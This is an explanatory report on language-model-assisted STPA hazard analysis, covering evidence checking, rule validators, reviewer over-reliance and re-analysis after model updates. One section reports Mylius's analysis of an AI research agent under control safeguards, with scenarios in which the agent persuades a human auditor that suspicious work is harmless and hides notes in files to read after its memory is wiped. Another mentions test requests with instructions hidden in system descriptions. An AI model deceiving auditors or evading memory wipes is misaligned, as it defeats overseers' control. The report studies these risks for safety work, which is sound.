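In 2021, the property company Zillow closed Offers, its division for buying and reselling homes, because it had predicted prices inaccurately. The matching risk in the catalogue is a lack of capability or robustness. LITMUS rejected this risk because its search found a text reporting that machine learning had predicted house prices with high accuracy.

The text and the incident report can both be correct. Some models predict prices well on researchers' test data, but that does not show that a particular company's model will keep doing so when the market changes. A hazard analysis is meant to establish whether a system could fail under bad conditions, and a good average result does not rule that out. LITMUS would likewise reject the risk of wrong advice about a gas heater if it were given an article reporting that chat assistants answer 95% of product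 questions correctly.

The rewritten description also left out what made the predictions dangerous, which was that the company would buy houses at prices based on them. It described a model that gives "accurate and reliable estimates" and helps users make decisions. In STPA terms, the control action was missing, so neither the search nor a reading of the description could reveal when that action would be unsafe. Tirupathi and colleagues had prompted the rewriting model to describe only the AI's tasks. They advise users to describe those tasks in detail, but the shop should add what people or other software do with the results.

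### Known incidents and invented negatives

Evidence is easier to find for incidents in a public database than for hazards of a new product. One of the rewritten descriptions, of a chatbot that learns from its conversations, is based on Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within 24 hours of its release in 2016 after it had posted racist messages. The description does not name Tay, but a web search for toxic content in such chatbots will easily find articles about it. Tirupathi and colleagues do not report excluding pages published after an incident. GPT-OSS-120B has probably seen many of these stories in training, so its score may be too high for the same reason. A stricter test would use only documents from before each incident.

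Some of the invented negatives are very easy, such as an offline spell-checker labelled as posing no risk of environmental harm, and these make a system look better than it is. Others have doubtful labels. In one, a program uses only payment records to calculate whether people qualify for credit, and the case is labelled as posing no risk of unfair discrimination. But income and spending differ between social groups, so a system that flags discrimination may be right, and the test would still count a false alarm. Wrong labels make a system look worse, so the net effect of the invented negatives is unclear.

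The two sets also differ in style, so a system could separate many of the examples without assessing the risk. The incidents became descriptions of ambitious products that aim to help people, while the negatives include narrow programs with fixed rules. A product team has a harder task, because it must decide which of 24 risks apply to a single AI product.

Checking against the literature is weakest for new hazards. If LITMUS finds no evidence either way, it treats the part as if the evidence contradicted it. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating such results as gaps in the evidence. They found fewer supporting passages for risks from several interacting agents than for discrimination, and LITMUS more often rejected the multi-agent risks even when they applied. Before July 2026, a search for evidence that agents under test might organise an attack over an unauthorised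 message board would probably have found little.

The same problem affects specific hazards. Researchers have written a great deal about false information from chatbots, but probably nothing about a shop's chatbot that fails to link a smell of eggs to a gas leak. The more precisely a team describes a hazard, the less evidence it can expect to find. LITMUS can therefore help a team justify keeping a hazard, but the team should not treat an empty search as a reason to delete one.

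### Rules that check the form

Fixed rules in code can check an analysis without relying on published evidence. The slot-filling tool by Tetteh and colleagues runs eight validators, small programs that look for particular words or missing fields in a finished analysis. Among other things, they flag vague constraints, standards that are not on a reference list, missing confidence levels and claims that the analysis is complete. The same text always gets the same verdict, and persuasive wording from a model can't override the rules.

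It can still satisfy them with a bad entry, as these examples for the shop show.

| Rule | An entry it flags | A bad entry it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints must be measurable | The agent must pass on reports of gas in a timely manner | The agent must pass on reports of gas within 24 hours |
| Standards must be on the reference list | The agent must comply with an invented standard for refunds | The agent must comply with ISO 13482, which is for personal care robots |
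| Somebody must be responsible | Large refunds must be checked | The supervisor must check every refund, including those the supervisor never sees |
| The analysis must not claim to be complete | This analysis is complete | The same analysis with a standard disclaimer |

The first bad entry is worse than the vague one because 24 hours is far too long for a gas leak. A model that receives an error message about the word "timely" may just replace it with a number.

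If the validators find errors, the export gate blocks the PDF and any email of the report, unless the engineer overrides it in writing. The tool still saves the analysis as plain text and data so that the engineer can see what needs fixing. Somebody could still forward the text version, so the gate mainly makes it harder to send out a faulty report by accident.

In tests on conventional machines, DeepSeek V3 returned eight answers that broke off early. The tool could not read them and recorded those slots as "not applicable". An auditor can trace this in the records, but "not analysed" would be a safer label because someone who reads only the report might conclude that no hazard exists there.

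An analysis can be well-formed and still be incomplete. In Claude Opus 4.8's analysis of the tool, all 156 constraints had a measurable condition, a way to verify it and a responsible controller. 118 of them cited a source that somebody could check, and the other 38 cited none, which is better than inventing one. But the rules, like the slots, cannot reveal a controller that the model left out. The rules also would not detect that GPT-4o's analyses of conventional machines listed only about a quarter as many unsafe control actions as Claude Sonnet 4's.

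### Twenty requests designed to cause mistakes

Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent the faults that rules in code find after the model has made them. They wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard, leaving out a type of unsafe control action or obeying an instruction hidden in the system description. They ran each request three times with each of five prompts, giving 300 answers. Each answer scored 0 if it was unsafe, 1 if partly safe and 2 if fully safe.

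| Instructions in the prompt | Mean score (of 2) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| Anthropic's general principles | 1.05 |
| The 21 principles on how to analyse hazards | 1.85 |

With the 21 principles, the share of requests with fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. The general principles of being helpful, honest and harmless made practically no difference, and adding them to the 21 principles produced no significant improvement. This is plausible, because the instruction "be honest" does not specify that a model should mark every standard for checking or explain why a slot is empty.

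The test partly measures whether the model follows instructions, since the principles spell out much of what the scoring rewards. Tetteh and colleagues wrote the principles without using the 20 requests, but they also defined the scoring, and no outside safety engineer has scored the answers. The scores also do not measure how many hazards a model finds. When the weaker pair of models analysed the tool itself, it listed fewer unsafe control actions with the 21 principles than without instructions. If that was not chance, the instructions may have led the models to leave out padding or real hazards.

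### What reviewers add and what they overlook

People can contribute knowledge that no search or rule contains. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. This is a minor fault in a supervised factory cell, but it is critical in the home of somebody with dementia, who may not react to a warning. Similarly, the shop's support staff may know how customers describe a gas leak. Experts also correct what models write, and in a study by Charalampidou and others that Siddique cites, about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT listed needed correction.

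Correcting a list is easier than noticing what is missing from it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. Both occur in aviation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also cites evidence that people rely too much on AI in medical diagnosis. How much people over-rely on a tool depends on the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result.

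There is less evidence on risk analyses drafted by a model. In *Privy* (2025), practitioners used a model to help assess the privacy risks of planned AI products. Some copied its suggestions unchanged, while others developed them further or made a point of writing down their own ideas first. One participant warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever looked good. These observations and opinions do not show how many risks people missed.

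*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which participants, mostly novices, judged whether proposed security threats were real. All 21 participants who had help from a language model took its first advice. The two groups with a model correctly identified 8.1 and 9.4 threats on average, compared with 6.0 and 7.4 in the two groups without one, but they were also more likely to accept threats that were not real. Because the participants started with a list of threats, the experiment cannot show whether they would have noticed a threat that the model had left out.

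Siddique models this kind of omission mathematically. Suppose a person working alone finds a share *h* of the hazards and a model finds a share *m*. If the person starts by reading the model's draft, the expected share they find together is

*Q* = *m* + (1 − *m*) *s* *t* *h*

Here *t* is the share of the usual time that the person still gets, and *s* is the share of the person's ability to find new hazards that remains after they read the draft. Siddique calculates *s* by multiplying three assumed values, which account for the draft narrowing what the person considers (0.8), most of the effort going into checking existing entries (0.3), and the person dropping some findings because the model did not have them (0.7). This gives *s* = 0.168. With *h* = 0.85, *m* = 0.65 and *t* = 0.6, *Q* is 0.68, so the person and the model together find fewer hazards than the person would have found alone.

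If the person works first and then asks the model for additions, the formula becomes

*Q* = *h* + (1 − *h*) *a* (1 − *r*) *m*

where *a* is the share of the model's new findings that the person accepts, and *r* measures how much the person's list narrows the model's search. With *a* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.3, *Q* is 0.90.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the second calculation leaves out the shortage of time, which Siddique says also affects the person's first draft. If the person again gets only 60% of the usual time, *h* falls to 0.51 and *Q* to 0.67, which is no better than starting with the model's draft. With 85% of the time, *Q* is 0.81. Having the person work first therefore helps only if the team sets aside enough time for it, and managers may be reluctant to do so once they have seen a model produce a draft in minutes.

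As Siddique points out, all these values are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The formula also shows how good a model must be for its draft to do no harm. Siddique puts this threshold at 0.74, but the formula gives 0.84, almost the same as the person's 0.85.

*Trusting the Tool* also supports the advice to work first, citing evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. It reports that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A link to a source might therefore help a reviewer judge a hazard on the list, but hazards missing from the list have no links to check.

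### When experts disagree

Tirupathi and colleagues had three experts answer three questions about each of 50 results from LITMUS.

| Question | Agreement between pairs of experts | All three experts agreed | LITMUS agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this part of the claim fit the product? | 87% | 40 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Is the passage relevant to the risk? | 67% | 27 of 50 | 38 of 47 |
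| Is LITMUS right about whether the passage supports the risk? | 62% | 22 of 50 | 42 of 49 |

The average agreement between pairs was 72%. The last column leaves out results for which the experts gave three different answers, since there was no majority. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS performs about as well as an expert, which is consistent with the figures. On the last question, LITMUS agreed with the majority 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the average expert, even though each expert's own vote counted towards the majority.

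But that majority is an unreliable standard. On the last question, the experts split two to one on 27 results, so a different third expert could have changed many of the answers treated as correct. The raters in the Farsight study agreed even less about how severe harms were. Tirupathi and colleagues argue that informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because the answer depends partly on which harms they care about. If only one reviewer thinks the shop's agent could reveal a dead customer's purchases to relatives, the team should still investigate that hazard.

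### Which check catches which fault

The four entries in this table could all come from an analysis of the shop's agent.

| Fault | Example | Published evidence | Rules in code | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | A constraint cites a standard that does not exist | Can show that no such source turns up | Catch it if they have a reliable list of standards | Catch it if they look it up |
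| Irrelevant | Toxic training data appears as a hazard of the refund tool | May support it with general articles about AI | Do not catch it | Often catch it, but may disagree |
| Vague | The agent must respond in a timely manner | Does not catch it, and broad claims find support easily | Catch listed words, but accept a bad number | Catch it if they try to turn it into a test |
| Missing | Nobody has considered that a customer may report a smell of eggs | Can suggest only risks that are in the catalogue | Catch empty slots for listed actions only | May find it, especially if they work before reading the draft |

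A team can test how well its reviewers notice missing hazards. It could remove ten valid hazards from the model's draft, give the reviewers the rest and count how many of the ten they add back. If they add back three, they would probably find an even smaller share of the hazards the model missed, since those are likely to be harder to find than the ten it found. Three out of ten is only a rough estimate, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Combining the results of several reviews would narrow this range.

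## Keeping a hazard analysis current as deployments change

Even a carefully reviewed analysis describes the product as it was when somebody wrote the description, and the models behind such products change quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released between January and 18 November 2026, 12 of them since 7 October. That is about one a week over the whole period, and one every three or four days in its last six weeks.

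Many of these are small or specialised models, so how often the leading model changes is a better guide. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

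A shop does not have to follow every release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and will not retire it before 9 November 2027, so a team could keep it for a year. But a new release can give the team reasons to switch sooner. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims that it blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests. Customers will like having fewer requests blocked, but the change also means that the safeguards behave differently from the ones the team analysed in Fable 5.1.

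### What an analysis costs by hand

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. Google estimated that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had done it at the start. At their 2026 pace, the four companies would release about 20 models in five months.

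In Google SRE's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes an analysis of software for adding road closures to Google Maps. Five engineers spent about 27 hours between them and found seven design flaws, three of them in the first hour and a half. The 27 hours included fixing the flaws, which was quick because nobody had built the software yet and the engineers only had to rewrite the design document. They covered only about 20% of the control structure, so analysing all of it at the same rate would take about 135 hours. Klein says his colleagues rarely finish an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first fifth.

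Scheduling meetings can delay a hazard analysis more than the work itself does. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week, and the analysis took about 50 hours of work over four months. The talk describes the result as accurate but not exhaustive. A language model that drafts entries between meetings could make such an analysis much faster if the people can meet more often to read them.

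### An STPA of an AI company's research agent

Mylius chose a harder subject than a road map. He started from Korbak and colleagues' published sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The sketch concerns an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, so the company uses safeguards that should work even if the agent tries to cause harm. A weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent both look for suspicious work, and a human auditor checks whatever they flag. Software connecting these parts passes on requests and wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

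Mylius focused on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and on one of his 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He picked four of the unsafe control actions and wrote a loss scenario for each.

- The team in charge of the safeguards detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because an important project would suffer and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
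- The command to wipe the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks whether the memory is really empty.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless.
- The agent hides notes to itself in files it is allowed to edit, and reads them after its memory has been wiped.

Only the second scenario involves a part that breaks. Mylius argues that a safety case for this agent would be stronger if it explicitly addressed such factors. For example, the company would have to show who can order a shutdown against the wishes of the research managers, and whether the same auditor always deals with the same agent.

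This is a useful addition, but it doesn't show that the method works better than others. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so a second analysis was likely to find more, and Mylius says that other systematic methods might find the same factors. He worked from a design on paper, without information from a company that runs such an agent, and recommends a trial on a real system as the next step.

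He also looked at the safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published by early 2025. These mention workshops, discussions with experts and forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. He argues that without such a method, a company cannot be very confident that it has found every important hazard. He proposes that developers publish the method they use, and that any company without a method let one or two people try STPA on a single threat.

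In *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025), a talk on the same work, Mylius says that a structured process lends itself well to automation. The paper explains that STPA divides the analysis into small tasks and links each result to the one it came from, so a person can check a model's work piece by piece. Mylius did not test this, and he cites Graydon and Lehman, who consider the use of language models for safety arguments experimental until research has validated it. The tools described earlier only partly support his claim, since a model can complete the small tasks but may also omit a controller from the control structure.

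### What developers and regulators ask for after a change

An outside review suggests that the gap Mylius found still existed in at least one case a year later. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deceiving people. The reviewers found no structured list of hazards with causes and severities, no argument that the list of threats was complete, and no sign of a recognised method of hazard analysis. They also want a safety case to name the events that would reopen it, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or a newly reported threat. Their criticism applies only to this one document.

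The EU AI Act has a trigger of this kind for products it classes as high-risk. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that a provider must have such a product reassessed after a "substantial modification". A new intended purpose counts, for instance if software that advised a person starts to decide by itself. An unplanned change also counts if it affects whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and even an updated software library can qualify if its effects are large enough. The Act is more lenient about changes the provider planned and assessed in advance. A shop could likewise analyse the hazards of a 500-euro refund limit while the limit is still 50 euros.

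Most shop assistants will not be high-risk products, so this rule will seldom force a shop to do anything. Nor will New York's RAISE Act, because it targets the developers of the most powerful models. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the act from January 2027, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Makers of medical devices have a stricter duty. According to *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), they must work out after every software update which safety documents it affects and whether they need further tests or safeguards.

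Researchers have proposed similar routines for AI agents. The strictest, in *Recursive Governance* (2026), covers agents whose behaviour is monitored against a stored baseline. A new version of the model makes the baseline meaningless, but the company's ordinary change control would miss the update because the supplier made it. The proposal therefore calls for suspending the agent, deleting the baseline and returning the agent to use only after it passes validation again.

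Suspending the agent can also be hazardous. If the shop's agent is offline when a heater recall begins, nobody may send the notices. If the supplier still offers the old version, the shop can keep it running while the team checks the new one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing the two versions and keeping a way to return to the old one. This works only if the comparison covers the hazards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, warns against installing an update merely because its average benchmark score is better. It suggests running targeted tests for small changes and re-evaluating the whole system when a change affects its core behaviour, its authority or its exposure to hazards.

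### Which parts to redo

STPA makes it fairly easy to find the parts of an analysis that a change affects, because every entry links to the ones above it. Mylius points out that a team can look up a changed component in the control structure and follow the links to the unsafe control actions, the scenarios and the claims in the safety case. If the analysis were written in ordinary prose, somebody would have to remember these connections.

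For the shop's agent, the starting point depends on the change.

| Change | Where to start again | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | Control structure | The new action, and its combinations with the old ones |
| Wider permission, such as a higher refund limit | Unsafe control actions for refunds | Amounts that used to be impossible, and who now has to approve them |
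| New prompt | Loss scenarios | Every scenario in which an instruction in the prompt was the safeguard |
| New model | Loss scenarios for everything the agent does | All test results, and what staff believe about the agent |
| New user group, such as care homes | Stakeholders and losses | Everything that follows from them |

Even a new tool with one action affects several parts of the hazard analysis. With slot enumeration, it adds four slots to the shop's 28. It also adds 14 ordered pairs of actions, since seven actions form 42 pairs and eight form 56. These pairs matter because harm often comes from a combination of actions. For example, an agent that can change a delivery address and send email could redirect a parcel and then send the confirmation to the thief. Somebody also has to reread the old scenarios, since a safeguard may have relied on the address being fixed.

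Replacing the model adds no slots, but it can change more of the analysis than adding any tool. The unsafe control actions mostly stay the same, because a second refund for the same order is wrong whichever model issues it. But the explanation of how each one could happen, and the evidence that it doesn't, may no longer hold. The old model might have missed the smell of eggs but refused every request for somebody else's address, while the new one notices the smell but gives out some addresses. The human supervisor may also have learned what the old agent's mistakes look like and keep watching for those. If the new model is much more capable, even the map may be wrong, because the agent may find connections that its predecessor could not use.

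Changing the model sometimes forces a change elsewhere in the system. Suppose the shop's software uses a setting that forces the model to call a particular tool, so that the agent always runs an identity check before it opens an account. TecAdmin notes that Fable 5.2 rejects requests with that setting. The error is harmless because the team will notice it at once, but a quick repair can create a hazard. If a developer removes the setting and writes "always check the customer's identity first" into the prompt, the code no longer enforces the check, and the model may not follow the instruction. The team would find this if it treated the repair as a change and looked up which scenarios relied on the setting.

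Updating only the affected parts of a hazard analysis can leave earlier omissions in place. Google SRE's road-closure software had the same weakness. It compared each new file of closures with the previous one and added whatever was new. If it failed to add a closure for a parade, the next comparison showed no difference, because the closure was already in the older file, and the map would keep sending drivers into the parade until it ended. Similarly, if the first version of a hazard analysis left out the smell of eggs, no later update will add it unless the change happens to concern gas. A team should therefore redo the whole analysis from time to time, even when nothing in particular has changed.

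### Comparing a new run with an old one

To see what a change has done, the team needs a record of the earlier run. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues saves each run's settings and a hash of the system description, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash does not detect changes to the product that nobody adds to the description, such as a higher refund limit. A team could detect these by also hashing the model's name, the prompt, the list of tools and the permissions, taken directly from the running system.

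If the shop reran the analysis after each change, the old and new lists would be hard to compare because they would differ in many places, mostly in wording. It is better to give the model the old entries with their identifiers and ask whether each one still holds and why, which keeps the list stable. But the old entries may also narrow what the model looks for, so an occasional analysis from scratch is still needed.

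The analysing model can change too. Suppose the shop analysed the old agent with one model in June and the new agent with another in November. Any difference between the reports could come from the change of agent or the change of analysing model. To separate the two, the team can have the November model analyse the June description as well, then compare that model's reports on the old and new agents. It could also have the model analyse the same description twice to see how much the reports differ when nothing has changed. If those differ in 20 hazards and the reports on the old and new agents differ in 22, the change of agent probably explains very little of the difference.

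Repeating an analysis exactly is getting harder. Tetteh and colleagues fixed the random seed and temperature so that others could reproduce their results, but Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of requests to Fable 5.2. A saved copy of the full report is therefore more useful than a record of the settings.

### When reading takes longer than writing

For the trail app, GPT-4o produced its 1,159 hazards in a few minutes. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 39 hours, which is more than the 27 hours in which Google's five engineers found and repaired seven flaws. At the same rate, the 50 merged hazards take an hour and 40 minutes. Two minutes is a rather optimistic assumption if the reviewer has to check whether a safeguard exists as well as whether the sentence makes sense.

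The difference in reading time grows with every model change. A shop that moved to the leading model every seven weeks, or about seven times a year, would spend 270 hours a year reading the full list each time, compared with about 12 for the merged list. If the team could tell which tenth of the full list a change affects, it would need about four hours per change, which is the best argument for keeping the links between entries.

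Merging hazards saves time but removes information. Each of the 50 merged hazards combines 23 original ones on average. One hazard in Hong and colleagues' list is that the app does not personalise its recommendations, support customisation or adapt to users' preferences and trends. These are at least three problems, and fixing one would leave the others in place. In the shop's analysis, "the agent issues wrong refunds" might replace separate entries for refunding the wrong person, refunding twice and refunding too much. A higher refund limit mainly affects the last of these, but a reviewer who sees only the merged entry cannot tell whether the original analysis covered it.

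The merged list also cannot show what was lost in merging. Unusual hazards are especially at risk, because a model has to put them somewhere, and the nearest group may be a poor fit. Human supervision may not catch this, because a person who checks only the group names will not see that "smell of eggs" has ended up under "complaints about product quality". The team should keep the original entries under each merged hazard, with their links to losses, and read a random sample. Reading 150 entries at two minutes each takes five hours. If none of the 150 is in the wrong group, up to about 21 of the 1,159 entries could still be misplaced, at the 95% confidence level.

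In the trial that Mylius proposes, people have to do more than read. Analysts first have to collect details from various people who know the system well, and afterwards somebody has to design and test the safeguards. A language model can draft questions for those conversations, but someone has to tell it about changes such as the warehouse's switch to a new address format last week. Fixing a product that is already in use also costs more than fixing the road-closure software did, since that software had not yet been built.

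### Events after the end of the training data

A model used for hazard analysis learns about the world from training data that ends some months before its release. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.2. The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known agent incident of the year, took place in July. A team that asked Fable 5.2, then the newest Claude model, for an agent's hazards in November would therefore have relied on training data from before the attack. If the team kept the model until its earliest retirement date, the data would be 17 months old.

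The gap is widest for the model's own failures. A model's training data normally contains no accounts of how that model behaved in real products, because the data predates the model. If the shop uses Fable 5.2 both in the agent and to analyse it, the analysis can at best draw on reports about earlier Claude models. This is another reason not to expect special insight from a model analysing a product built on itself.

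A training cutoff probably does little harm to the general part of the analysis. Refunds to the wrong person and leaked addresses were hazards long before 2026, and a model can apply the four types of unsafe control action to a tool that was not in its training data. The cutoff matters more in step four, where the analysts ask how a hazard could arise. An older model will not have been trained on a new way to hide instructions in an email, or on a new behaviour of agents that share a notes field.

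Other sources can fill parts of this gap. A search tool such as LITMUS can find papers and articles from after the cutoff, but research on a new model takes time to be published. Incident reports describe what went wrong elsewhere, such as the messages between agents in the July attack. The supplier's release notes list changes such as the rejected tool setting. For a model that came out last week, only tests and trial conversations can show how it behaves in this shop.

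Mylius's tables show where new information belongs. Test results go into the controllers' process models. Incident reports confirm or contradict the causes in the loss scenarios. Monitoring supplies feedback and belongs on the control structure. Sorting the material this way is better than pasting many articles into the prompt, because the team can see which entry each new fact changed.

### Cheaper drafts and the missing evidence on incidents

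Drafting has become cheaper, since a model can write hundreds of entries for a few dollars. Formal checks on a draft, such as searching for empty slots or missing units, cost almost nothing once somebody has written the code. It is unclear whether a finished analysis is also cheaper. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Tetteh and colleagues compare the total hours of teams with and without a model, and none of the experiments described so far had a model update an existing analysis after a real change to a product. The savings from redoing only the affected parts are therefore plausible but unmeasured.

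The evidence on incidents comes from STPA done by hand. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems, that each analysis takes engineer-weeks, and that the method has found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage. This is Google's account of its own work, and it does not compare outages with and without the method. The pilot's figure of four incidents is also an estimate of what might have happened. None of the studies of model-drafted analyses discussed here followed a product afterwards to see whether it had fewer incidents or its team noticed problems earlier.

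A simple before-and-after comparison would not show whether a change caused a rise or fall in reported problems. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* mentions TruDi, a medical device for which reports of wrong positions and injured patients came in after the maker had added an AI function. The reports did not identify the AI as the cause. Similarly, a shop could not tell from this comparison alone whether a new model had caused a rise in complaints, or whether a hazard analysis had caused a fall.

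Incidents are also too rare for one team to learn much from counting them. Suppose one change in five leads to an incident, and a good analysis would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 200 changes with the analysis and 200 without. A team that changes its model seven times a year would take about 57 years to make that many changes, so such a study would have to include many companies.

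A team could measure how long a hazard lasts before anyone notices it, which would be quicker than waiting for losses. In 2021, a program at Google that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use received wrong figures and planned to cut a critical service's share. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that the program delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a message about it, and the cut then caused a major outage. The hazard had existed for weeks by then. A shop's team could similarly record the date when a refund limit first existed only as a sentence in the prompt and the date when they found out. They could then count the days between the two, even if no customer ever exploited the weakness.
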